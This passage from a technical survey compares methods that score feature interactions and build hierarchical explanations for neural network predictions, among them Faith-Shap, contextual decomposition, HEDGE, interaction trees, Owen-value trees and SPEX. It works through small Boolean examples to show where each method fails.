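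Faith-Shap is the natural choice for a short formula that predicts the effect of masking. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that Faith-Shap recovers v exactly if v contains no interactions above the chosen order. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends the regression to a selected list of interactions in order to estimate single-feature Shapley values more accurately.

These scores can disagree even about sign. Tsai and colleagues consider 11 people, where a group of at most one person has a payoff of zero and a larger group has a payoff equal to its number of people minus 0.1 for each pair. With a maximum order of two, Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the formula's −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1, because it gives more weight to small contexts, where reaching the two-person minimum matters most. The Shapley interaction index gives 0. Tsai and colleagues proposed Faith-Shap, and their example favours it,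 just as the earlier example favoured Shapley-Taylor, so neither shows which index is best for every purpose.

### Scores from derivatives and weights

For a network with smooth inputs, the interaction between two features can also come from a second derivative, which measures how the effect of one feature changes as the other changes. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which averages this derivative between a baseline x′ and the input x:

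Γ(i,j) = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) ∫∫ αβ · [∂²f/∂xi∂xj at x′ + αβ(x − x′)] dα dβ.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Averaging matters because the derivative at the input may be zero if the output has already levelled off. The scores for all ordered pairs, including each feature paired with itself, add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Γ is on a different scale from the earlier scores. For x1x2 with inputs of 1 and baselines of 0, Γ(1,2) and Γ(2,1) are each 1/4. The remaining half is split between Γ(1,1) and Γ(2,2), which Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects, although changing either feature alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0. The Harsanyi effect assigns the full output of 1 to the pair.

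Integrated Hessians handles only pairs of features. It also needs an adjustment for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), because these networks are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, the smooth function (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), without retraining the network. A smaller β makes the integral easier to approximate but makes the function differ more from the original network.

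The method's main advantage is speed on long inputs, because one calculation of second derivatives covers all pairs of features. With few features, it was slower than other methods in the paper's tests. With 500 features, however, a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs.

Neural Interaction Detection, the method that Tsang and colleagues introduced, reads interactions from the weights and doesn't need a baseline. It assumes that features interact when they have strong connections to the same unit in the first hidden layer. The strength of a group S is

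Σ z_r · min |W_ri|,

where the sum runs over the first-layer units r, the minimum is over the features i in S, and W_ri is the weight from feature i to unit r. The factor z_r measures the unit's possible influence on the output. It comes from multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the paths.

The method needs little computation to handle large groups because, at each unit, it ranks the features by absolute weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on. With p features, this gives at most p − 1 candidates per unit instead of 2^p. The result describes the whole network, not one prediction, and has no sign. The method applies only to feed-forward networks, so it cannot analyse a transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

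Large weights do not always indicate an interaction, since a network may use the same unit for two separate effects. Tsang and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by training a small extra network for each feature to capture its individual effect. They measured AUC, the chance that a true interaction ranks above a false one. The extra networks raised AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one test function but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another, where they captured part of a real interaction.

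Liu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, use the weights differently, starting with only the strongest connections and gradually adding weaker ones. A group of features appears when its features are connected to the output and disappears when another feature joins them. The gap between the weight thresholds at which the group appears and disappears measures its strength. They prove that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the scores of groups that appear both before and after the change. Like Neural Interaction Detection, the method handles groups larger than pairs in feed-forward networks.

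### Why the sign matters

A tempting way to build a tree is to join the two features with the largest positive interaction. This works for f but fails for a closely related function, g = (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4). In both functions, the correct groups are {1,2} and {3,4}. The joint effect of two features depends on how many of the other two are present:

| Pair | No others | One other | Both others | Shapley interaction index |
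|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, within a group, such as {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2/3 |
| f, across groups, such as {1,3} | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |
| g, within a group, such as {1,2} | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2/3 |
| g, across groups, such as {1,3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |

The index is the average of the three columns before it. In f, joining the pair with the largest signed score correctly groups features 1 and 2. In g, the largest signed score is +1/3, so the same rule joins features from different groups. Features 1 and 2 have a negative score in g because either one can substitute for the other.

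Exchanging 0 and 1 in the inputs and the output turns f into g, so g(x) = 1 − f(1 − x), where 1 − x switches every input. Switching one member of a pair reverses the sign of their interaction, so switching both leaves it unchanged. Subtracting the output from 1 then reverses the sign. The exchange also swaps contexts where neither of the other features is present with contexts where both are. The Shapley interaction index weights these equally, so every pair's score in g is exactly the negative of its score in f.

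The reversal can occur within a single network. Suppose a network computes f and an analyst always explains the score of the predicted class. For the all-ones input with a baseline of zeros, the value function is that of f. For the all-zeros input with a baseline of ones, the network predicts class 0, whose score is 1 − f, and the value function is that of g. A rule based on the largest signed score would find the correct groups for the first input but the wrong ones for the second.

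Ranking by magnitude fixes the problem for some scores:

| Score | f, within | f, across | g, within | g, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | +2/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | +7/10 | −3/10 | −7/10 | +3/10 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | +5/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Harsanyi effect | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The first two scores give the pairs within a group the largest magnitude in both functions. Shapley-Taylor produces a tie in g because it gives half of the total weight to contexts with no other features. The Harsanyi effect uses only those contexts and selects the wrong pairs in g, whether or not the analyst ignores the sign.

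Neural Interaction Detection avoids the reversal if the network's wiring matches the function. For example, f can be built from the first-layer units max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and max(0, x3 + x4 − 1), and g from max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) and max(0, 1 − x3 − x4), with one later unit combining the two in each network. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} then have strength 1 in both networks, and pairs across groups have strength 0. But features 1 and 3 also interact in f, through the later unit, and the method misses this because it checks for shared units only in the first layer.

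The magnitude of a score can also miss an interaction, because positive and negative joint effects can cancel in the average. Take a majority vote among three features, which outputs 1 when at least two are present. Any two features have a joint effect of +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present, so their Shapley interaction index is 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues present this as a flaw in the index, and Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. However, Faith-Shap also gives 0. Swapping 0 and 1 in both the inputs and the output leaves a majority vote unchanged, so any score whose sign flips under the swap must be 0. Listing the joint effect separately for each context size (the number of other features present) shows both the +1 and the −1.

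### Cost and current tools

Computing the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap exactly for n features generally requires the network's output on all 2^n masked inputs. The number of scores also grows. With 70 features, there are 2,415 pairs and 54,740 groups of three.

Dhamdhere and colleagues reduced the computation by first selecting features with large individual scores and then calculating interactions only among those. This can discard the most important interactions. In an example from Janizek and colleagues, a network computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on. When both are on, the output is the same as at the all-zero baseline and each feature has an individual score of zero, so selecting by individual score would remove both features and miss their interaction.

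The Python package *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) calculates 18 interaction indices and related quantities exactly for small inputs. An input with 16 features requires 65,536 evaluations. For tables, it can fill in missing features with or without conditioning on the others. Muschalik and colleagues recommend k-SII as the default index. It is a version of the Shapley interaction index adjusted so that the scores up to order k add up to the total. For the largest groups it covers, its scores equal those of the original index.

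For longer inputs, analysts estimate the scores from a sample of masked inputs. Tsai and colleagues compared how many evaluations each index needed to reach the same average error on reviews of 15 words. Faith-Shap needed 887, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. They used regression for Faith-Shap and random orderings of the features for the other two, so the estimation methods may explain much of the difference.

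ProxySHAP, a method from Thies and colleagues, works with any of these indices. It runs the network on a sample of masked inputs, fits a set of decision trees to the results and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. It can use the same sample to correct for differences between the trees and the network. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than earlier estimators, including ProxySPEX, which relies on sparse Fourier coefficients. Many of the tabular models were built from decision trees, which may favour the method, but its errors were also lower on transformers and other neural networks.

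The correction does not always help. For groups of up to k features out of n, its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the sample is much larger than n^(k−1). For triples among 70 features, that means far more than 4,900 evaluations. On CLIP, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

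Without the correction, ProxySHAP can handle more than 1,000 features, but its scores carry over the trees' errors. It gives a score of zero to any group whose features never appear together on one path through a tree, so it can miss weak interactions. At this size, exact scores for comparison are available only for some models. Thies and colleagues used exhaustive evaluation only up to 25 features, which requires about 34 million masked inputs. For larger tables, they calculated exact scores from models built from decision trees. They had no exact scores for CLIP. When exact scores are unavailable, an analyst can still test the fitted trees on masked inputs left out of the fitting and repeat the estimate with a new sample.

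| Choice | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Pieces of one word or object dominate the strongest interactions | Merge the pieces and recalculate |
| Baseline | A feature has no effect in any group | Check whether its baseline equals its real value |
| Baseline | Signs change under another type of baseline | Look for correlated features and state which question the baseline answers |
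| Output | Most interactions are negative when the probability is near 1 | Recalculate in logits |
| Score | A pair scores zero, but its joint effect varies with context | Report the joint effect for each context size |
| Ranking | The groups change when the predicted class changes | Rank by the magnitude of the Shapley interaction index or Faith-Shap, and report the sign separately |
| Weight-based detection | Features with only separate effects appear to interact | Add single-feature networks during training and compare the results with and without them |
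| Estimator | Scores change with a new sample of masked inputs | Use more evaluations, fewer features or a lower maximum order |

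## Building a tree for one prediction

After choosing a baseline, an output and a score, an analyst must decide which groups to show. A sentence of 20 words contains about a million groups, but a binary tree over it contains only 19 besides the single words. Some algorithms choose those 19 by joining words from the bottom up, and others by splitting the sentence from the top down. Others take the tree from outside the network, for instance from grammar, and use the network only to score its nodes.

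### Contextual decomposition

Agglomerative contextual decomposition, the bottom-up method of Singh and colleagues, scores a group by tracking its contribution through the network. At every layer, the method splits each unit's value into β, the part that comes from the group, and γ, the rest. The β at the logit is the group's score. Computing one score takes about as much computation as one run of the network.

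In a layer with weights W and bias b, the weights act on β and γ separately, and the two parts share the bias in proportion to their size:

β_new = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

The formula for γ is the same with the roles exchanged. At a ReLU unit, the rule is

β_new = max(0, β) and γ_new = max(0, β + γ) − max(0, β).

An earlier version of contextual decomposition, designed for recurrent networks, used different rules for the bias and the activation. Singh and colleagues changed both because the earlier rules worked poorly on deep image classifiers.

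The ReLU rule stops the scores from adding up to the unit's output. Suppose a unit receives +3 from a group and −2 from the rest of the input, so it outputs 1. The group's β is 3. If the analyst scores the rest of the input as a group instead, its β is max(0, −2) = 0. The two scores add up to 3, although the unit's output is 1.

When all the contributions have the same sign, however, the rules can hide an interaction. A small network can compute f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) with the units h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = max(0, x3 + x4 − 1) and the output h1 + h2 − max(0, h1 + h2 − 1). With all inputs at 1, features 1 and 2 each contribute 1 to h1 and take half of the bias of −1, so each gets a β of 1/2, although neither could switch the unit on alone. The later unit's bias is split in the same way. As a result, every feature scores 1/4, every pair 1/2 and every group of three 3/4. The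 pair {1,2} scores the same as {1,3}, so no procedure that relies on these scores can find the two groups in this network.

To build the tree, the algorithm first scores every single feature. It then repeats three steps:

1. Add to the tree every waiting group whose score is close enough to the highest one. A setting controls the margin, at 90% for text and 95% for images.
2. Create new candidates by extending each added group by one adjacent word or pixel.
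3. Rank each candidate by its score minus the score of the group before it grew.

On text, the procedure ends when it has selected all the words. On images, it runs for a preset number of rounds and then merges the remaining groups one by one. For ImageNet photographs, Singh and colleagues started from patches instead of pixels to save computation.

*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes the ranking score as the difference between the combined group and "the original groups". The plural suggests subtracting the scores of both parts, which would give zero for an additive function, but the 2018 algorithm subtracts only the score of the group that grew.

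The resulting trees can still show what a network relies on. In a photograph that an ImageNet classifier labelled "puck", Singh and colleagues' method selected one patch around the puck and another around a hockey player's skates. The score for "puck" rose clearly above those for the other likely classes only when the two patches merged. Singh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to treat skates as evidence for a puck.

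### Tests with students and altered images

Singh and colleagues ran human tests with eleven graduate students at their university, all of whom had taken a class in machine learning. The students saw explanations for datasets of film reviews, MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs. The study compared the trees with contextual decomposition without a tree, occlusion (the drop in output when a baseline replaces a group of features) and integrated gradients, which scores single features from derivatives.

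One task was to pick the more accurate of two networks. The weaker network was a copy of the stronger one with 25% of its weights shuffled for reviews and digits, and 0.8% for ImageNet. Shuffling lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on reviews, from 97.7% to 79.6% on digits and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet. Every question showed one input that only the first network classified correctly and one that only the second did, so the students could not just count errors. Each student made 36 comparisons, three for every combination of dataset and method.

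In the other task, the students ranked the four kinds of explanation by how much each made them trust the network.

| Dataset | Picking the more accurate network | Ranking by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Trees did significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not than contextual decomposition without a tree | Trees ranked above all three (p < 0.005) |
| MNIST | Trees did about as well as the others | Only the difference from occlusion was significant |
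| ImageNet | Only the trees beat chance, but their leads over the other methods were not significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15) | Trees ranked above all three (p < 0.005), with an average of 3.5 out of 4 |

Contextual decomposition without a tree is the most informative comparison, because it scores features in the same way and differs mainly in lacking the hierarchy. The trees gave no significant advantage over it in picking the better network on any dataset. The trust rankings favour the trees more clearly, but the students ranked only explanations of correct predictions. Their rankings show which display they preferred, but a display can inspire trust without helping anyone notice a mistake. Singh, Ha and Yu later described the ImageNet result as a substantial improvement and left out the p-values.

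Singh and colleagues also tested whether the hierarchies stay similar under adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make the network misclassify it. For each of five attacks, they took 100 predictions on MNIST, ranked the pixels by the order in which they joined the hierarchy, and correlated the rankings before and after the attack. The average correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when occlusion scores replaced contextual decomposition in the same algorithm.

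Singh and colleagues took this stability as evidence that the hierarchy captures fundamental features of an image. But it is weak evidence about the network, because an algorithm that always joined pixels from left to right would have a correlation of 1 without using the network. A successful attack also changes the prediction, so a faithful explanation might have to change too.

### Interaction trees

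Zhang and colleagues also join neighbours from the bottom up, but their score subtracts the separate contributions of all the words in a group. For a group S, the interaction benefit is

B([S]) = φ([S]) − Σ φ(a).

Here φ([S]) is the Shapley value of the whole group as a single player, and φ(a) is the Shapley value of a feature a in S when the rest of S is missing. If S consists of two smaller groups S1 and S2, the benefit splits into two parts within the groups and one between them:

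B([S]) = B([S1]) + B([S2]) + B_between(S1, S2)

The algorithm does not simply join the two neighbours with the largest benefit between them. It joins the neighbours a and b with the largest ratio

r(a,b) = |B_ab| / (|B_ab| + |B_a′a| + |B_bb′| + |φ_a| + |φ_b|),

where B_ab is the benefit between a and b, a′ is the neighbour to the left of a, and b′ is the neighbour to the right of b. The ratio is high when a and b interact strongly compared with what either does alone or with its other neighbour. Because it uses magnitudes, a redundant pair can join as early as a cooperating one.

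In the four-input function, with the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the first step compares three pairs. Features 1 and 2, treated as a single player, switch the output on unless 3 and 4 both come before them, which happens in a third of random orders of the three players, so φ([{1,2}]) = 2/3. Neither feature has any effect without the other, so the pair's benefit is also 2/3. Features 2 and 3 as a single player also have a Shapley value of 2/3, but each has a value of 1/2 when the other is absent, because 2 can still switch the output on with 1, and 3 with 4. Their benefit is therefore 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/3. Every single feature has a Shapley value of 1/4.

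| Step | Possible join | Benefit between the parts | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with 2 | +2/3 | 4/9 |
| 1 | 2 with 3 | −1/3 | 2/13 |
| 1 | 3 with 4 | +2/3 | 4/9 |
| 2 (after joining 1 and 2) | {1,2} with 3 | −1/6 | 2/21 |
| 2 (after joining 1 and 2) | 3 with 4 | +2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | {1,2} with {3,4} | −1/3 | only choice |

The algorithm finds both groups. It also finds them in g = (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4), where the first-step ratios are the same but the benefits within the groups are −2/3 instead of +2/3.

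The −1/3 at the top of the tree for f combines two effects. Zhang and colleagues divide the benefit between two groups into interactions that involve members of both, and changes in each group's internal benefit when the other group is absent. For {1,2} and {3,4}, the cross-group part is −1, the same as the four-way Harsanyi effect. Each pair's internal benefit is 1 when the other pair is absent and 2/3 when it may be present, which adds 1/3 per pair. The total is −1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the redundancy between the pairs is three times the magnitude of the node's value.

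Zhang and colleagues estimated the Shapley values for real sentences by sampling. The estimates stabilized after about 1,000 samples, but they remained less stable for BERT than for the other networks. An analyst should therefore build the tree more than once and check which joins recur.

### Ties, greedy choices and binary splits

In the first step above, joining 1 with 2 ties with joining 3 with 4. The tie is harmless because the algorithm makes both joins, whichever comes first. The four-way AND has no correct order, and all pairs have the same benefit of 1/3. The algorithm still returns the tree that joins 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, as it did for f. This happens because features 1 and 4 have only one neighbour each, which makes the denominator of the ratio smaller for pairs at the ends. The ratio is 2/7 for {1,2} and {3,4} but 2/9 for {2,3}.

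Two functions with different structures can therefore produce the same tree, and the difference appears only in the benefits. The benefits are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 for f, and 1/3 each for the four-way AND. Reordering the words would reveal the problem in an artificial function, but reordering a sentence usually changes its meaning.

A greedy algorithm also never undoes a join. Suppose four words have similarities of 4 between the first and second, 5 between the second and third, 4 between the third and fourth, and 0 otherwise. A greedy algorithm that joins the most similar items joins the two middle words first, then adds the outer ones. This tree has a Dasgupta's cost of 38, where the cost is lower when similar items join early. A tree that joins the first two words and the last two has a cost of 36, but the algorithm can't build it after joining the middle words.

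Forcing every join to have two parts creates nodes with no counterpart in the function. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a test on 2,048 Boolean functions, where some true groups have more than two members, so no binary tree could match the reference perfectly. One remedy is to merge a node with its parent when the alternatives score about the same. Another is to group tokens without building a tree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats tokens as points in a graph and weights the link between each pair by its interaction score. The Louvain algorithm then looks for communities, which are groups with dense links inside and sparse links between them. A community can have any number of members, but the groups do not show how one phrase combines with another.

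### Splitting from the top

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, which works in the opposite direction, starting with the whole text. At each step, it considers every way to cut one of the current spans in two, calculates the interaction between the two pieces, and makes the cut with the lowest interaction score. Splitting a text of n words into single words takes n − 1 cuts.

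The score is the Shapley interaction index, with the current spans as the features and the probability of the predicted class as the output. To limit the computation, HEDGE considers only two neighbouring spans as context, so each score needs at most 16 masked versions of the text. HEDGE then runs the network on each span alone and labels the span with the score for the predicted class minus the highest score for any other class.

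Chen and colleagues argue that bottom-up methods make more mistakes because starting with many small pieces makes the interaction scores less accurate, and early errors carry over into later joins. In their example, the negative review "a waste of good performance", a bottom-up version of their method combined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree, while HEDGE kept "waste of good" together. However, a wrong first cut in a top-down method separates words permanently.

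The lowest score means the most negative one, not the one closest to zero, and this causes an error of the kind that signed scores cause in bottom-up merging. The interaction across a first cut is the output with everything present, minus the outputs of the two pieces, plus the output for the empty input:

| First cut | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| After feature 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After feature 2 | −1 | +1 |
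| After feature 3 | 0 | 0 |

HEDGE cuts f in the right place because the two halves of f are redundant. In g, both halves are necessary, so the correct cut has the highest score, and HEDGE separates feature 1 or feature 4 from its partner instead. Ranking cuts by magnitude would not help, because the correct cut has a magnitude of 1 in both functions and the algorithm would avoid it in both.

Some of the evidence for HEDGE doesn't test its trees. Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on short film reviews, it fell by 0.479 with HEDGE's scores and by 0.464 with scores from leaving out one word at a time. HEDGE scores each word by giving the network that word alone, so any tree would give the same word scores. Chen and colleagues also tested the phrases, using a cohesion score that measures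 the effect of scattering a phrase's words through the sentence.

The trees are more useful for comparing two networks on the same input. BERT correctly classified one positive review that a recurrent network got wrong. HEDGE's tree for BERT kept "not a bad" together as a positive phrase. In the recurrent network, "not" and "bad" did not interact, and "bad" pushed the rating down.

### Scoring a phrase apart from its sentence

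To measure the effect of combining two phrases, an analyst needs to know what each contributes on its own, which occlusion does not show. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "interesting" in a sentence that contains "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so occlusion gives the word a negative score, although it is positive by itself.

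Contextual decomposition is meant to isolate the phrase, but Jin and colleagues showed that its scores still depend on the surrounding words. The share of the bias that goes to β depends on the size of γ, which comes from the rest of the sentence. In the small network for f, feature 1 has a β of 1/2 at the unit h1 when x2 is 1, but a β of 0 when x2 is 0, because β then includes the whole bias.

Their solution is to average over contexts. A language model proposes replacements for the N words around the phrase, and the score is the average effect of masking the phrase across those replacements:

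score(p) = average of [output with p − output with p masked]

If N is large enough to cover the sentence, the score no longer depends on the original context. Jin and colleagues based two algorithms on this score. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) replaces the phrase with padding and compares the outputs, so it works on any network. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) averages inside the network instead. At each activation function σ, it records the unit's input h in every sampled context and sets β_new to the average of σ(h) − σ(h − β). Both algorithms drew 20 samples for 10 surrounding words in the experiments.

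Jin and colleagues compared the scores of phrases with people's ratings of the same phrases in film reviews:

| Method | Correlation for BERT | Correlation for a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The phrase alone as input | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.37 | 0.19 |
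| Original contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Sampling the context clearly helped on BERT, but on the recurrent network it did barely better than giving the network the phrase alone. The ratings come from people, so a high correlation shows that the scores are plausible, and scores for a network that reads phrases differently from people should not match the ratings. The tree in this test came from a grammatical parse in the dataset, not from the scores. For another task, identifying the relation between two entities in a sentence, Jin and colleagues built the trees with Singh and colleagues' clustering algorithm.

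Averaging over contexts introduces another error when words usually occur together. Suppose the sampled context of each word in a pair contains the other word with probability p, and any different word sampled in its place acts like a blank. The gain from combining the words, which is the pair's score minus the two separate scores, then equals (1 − 2p) times their real interaction. If p is close to 0, the measurement is accurate. If p is 1/2, the gain is zero for every pair, as in the four-input function when the context consists of fair coin flips. For a fixed expression such as "Hong Kong", a good language model will often restore the missing half, so p may exceed 1/2, which would reverse the sign of the gain. An analyst can avoid this error by preventing the language model from proposing the other word.

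### Joining words that are not neighbours

All the tree-building algorithms so far join only adjacent words or spans. If the features of f appear in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, no such algorithm can form {1,2} or {3,4}, whatever score it uses. For this order, the method of Zhang and colleagues first joins 1 with 3 (tied with joining 2 and 4), then adds 2 and finally adds 4. The benefits at these joins are −1/3, +5/6 and +1/2, and a reader cannot tell from the tree that its groups are wrong.

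Zhang and colleagues measured how often this restriction matters in practice. At each join, they checked whether any pair of non-adjacent groups had a higher ratio than the adjacent pair that the algorithm had chosen. If so, they counted an error. The rates for networks trained on film reviews were:

| Join | BERT | ELMo | Convolutional network | Recurrent network (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
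| Second | 0% | 6% | 2% | 13% |
| Third | 0% | 12% | 2% | 19% |
| Fourth | 3% | 15% | 7% | 15% |
| Fifth | 3% | 16% | 7% | 14% |

These rates probably understate the problem. Two adjacent groups have at most two other neighbours in total, but two non-adjacent groups can have four, and the benefit with each neighbour increases the denominator of the ratio. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the benefit for features 1 and 2 is twice as large in magnitude as the benefit for features 1 and 3, but their ratios are nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.29. A non-adjacent pair therefore has to interact much more strongly than an adjacent one before the test counts an error. The test also stops at the fifth join and covers only short reviews.

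Other tasks depend more on distant words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, give an example from natural language inference, where a network decides whether one sentence follows from another. The decisive words are "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other. Their algorithm can join any two groups. It starts with an existing method for scoring features and measures how much each group's score changes when the other group is missing:

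interaction(a,b) = |score(a) − score(a without b)| + |score(b) − score(b without a)|

The two groups with the largest value join first. Ju and colleagues applied the idea to leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of deleting a group, and to LIME, which fits a linear formula to the network's outputs on masked inputs. They then deleted each method's top-ranked words from film reviews and inference examples and measured how far BERT's probability for its original prediction fell. The average fall was 63.6 percentage points with a leave-one-out hierarchy and 52.5 with plain leave-one-out scores. For LIME, it was 68.5 with a hierarchy and 62.5 without. On both datasets, the leave-one-out hierarchy also did better when it could join any two groups than when it could join only neighbours.

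Since that last comparison changes only the joining rule, it is good evidence that the restriction loses useful groups. But Ju and colleagues warn that this kind of test tends to favour methods that work by deletion. They also found that, on film reviews, joining words at random did slightly better than using no hierarchy, so part of the gain may come simply from removing words in groups.

Free joining also has drawbacks. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs to compare at the first step instead of 19, and the groups no longer form continuous phrases that a reader can follow.

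The leave-one-out version also fails on f, even without a restriction on neighbours. Its interaction score is twice the magnitude of the joint effect when all the other features are present. That effect is 0 for features 1 and 2, because 3 and 4 keep the output on, and −1 for features 1 and 3, because deleting both breaks both pairs. The algorithm therefore joins features from different pairs and ends with either {1,3} and {2,4} or {1,4} and {2,3}, both of which are wrong.

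With the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the algorithms recover these groups:

| Algorithm | f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) | g = (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction tree | Both | Both |
| HEDGE | Both | Neither |
| Free joining with leave-one-out scores | Neither | Both |

HEDGE's first split compares the two pieces with nothing else present, while leave-one-out scores compare two features with everything else present. Each method works for only one of the two functions. The interaction tree works for both, as long as the members of each group are neighbours, because it averages over contexts and ranks by magnitude.

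### Trees fixed in advance

An analyst can also choose the tree first and use it to divide the credit for a prediction among the features, usually with the Owen value. An ordinary Shapley value uses every combination of the other features, whereas an Owen value uses only those in which each branch that splits off on the path from the root to the feature is either entirely present or entirely absent. In a binary tree, the credit for feature i is the average effect of adding i when each of these branches is present half of the time.

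This makes the calculation much cheaper, but the result depends on the tree. For f, with all inputs at 1 and baselines of 0, four trees give these credits:

| Tree | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} with {3,4} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,3} with {2,4} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, then 3, then 4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| {3,4}, then 1, then 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

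All four features play the same role in the function, but the third tree gives feature 4 no credit. This is because the tree combines feature 4 with {1,2,3} only as a block, and that block is already enough to switch the output on. The first two trees give identical credits, although only one of them matches the function. A fixed tree is therefore an assumption, which can be wrong even when the credits look plausible and add up to the output.

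For text, the tree can come from grammar. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) parses the sentence and calculates Shapley values for its phrases at each level of the tree. It treats each phrase as a single feature and does not use the Owen formula. The parse depends only on the sentence, so the tree is the same for every network, including one with random weights. The values can show how strongly a network responds to a noun phrase, but they cannot show that the network processes noun phrases as units.

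For images, the standard choice is a grid that halves the picture again and again. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, replace the grid with a tree that follows colour and shape. Starting from single pixels, their algorithm merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter,

which it calculates for the merged region. The network's outputs play no part in this. They matter only later, when the method opens the branches with the most credit and divides it further, until it has used up a budget of 100 to 1,000 network evaluations.

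An experiment by Rashid and colleagues shows how much the tree matters. With the same network and budget on 100 images, leaving the colour term out of the formula reduced the best overlap between the highlighted region and the object's true outline by 24%. Leaving out the perimeter reduced it by about 4%. They also asked 20 people to rank four kinds of explanation for four images each, and ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings. A tree that follows visible edges will produce highlights with clean edges, which people may like whether or not the network uses those edges.

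*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the network's outputs to build the tree. An edge detector first cuts the image into segments. The algorithm then merges adjacent segments that produce similar outputs when the network receives each one alone, and calculates Owen values over the resulting tree. But two segments with similar outputs don't necessarily interact. In the four-input function, every feature produces 0 alone, so comparing these outputs can't identify feature 1's partner.

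Zhou and colleagues want the hierarchy to be consistent, meaning that if the network recognises a dog in a small segment, it should also recognise one in any larger segment containing that segment. Their proof that O-Shap guarantees this assumes that the output for a merged segment is roughly the average of its parts' outputs. An interaction can break that assumption. For example, if a network computes the exclusive-or of two segments, the output is 1 for either segment alone and 0 for both together.

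O-Shap's results on ImageNet photographs were mixed. Its highlights overlapped with the objects' outlines better than those of SHAP, a standard package for Shapley values (0.34 against 0.28), but agreed less well with the boxes people had drawn around the objects (0.47 against 0.61). Both measures compare the highlights with the object's location, so neither tests whether the network combines the segments in the order the tree shows.

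## Testing whether large interactions contain smaller ones

Every merge tree places small groups inside large ones, whether or not the small groups interact. Testing whether strong interactions contain smaller strong ones therefore requires a list of the strongest interactions from a method that doesn't assume nesting. For a 300-word review, computing all the Fourier coefficients would take 2^300 runs of the model. But if most coefficients are close to zero, a well-chosen sample of masked inputs is enough to find the large ones.

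### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, uses masks that add the coefficients together in a small number of sums and then separates them. In its usual setting, it works like this:

1. Draw eight random sets of words. There are 256 ways to select some of these sets. For each one, keep every word that belongs to an odd number of the selected sets, mask the rest and run the model.
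2. Take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. The result is 256 sums, and each coefficient of the full function contributes to exactly one of them.
3. Repeat the 256 runs after switching a chosen set of words between kept and masked. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, its sign flips when that coefficient's group shares an odd number of words with the switched set. Each repetition gives one yes-or-no clue about which words are in the group.
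4. When the clues identify a group, subtract its coefficient from the other sums that include it. This may leave another coefficient alone in its sum, so the search continues.

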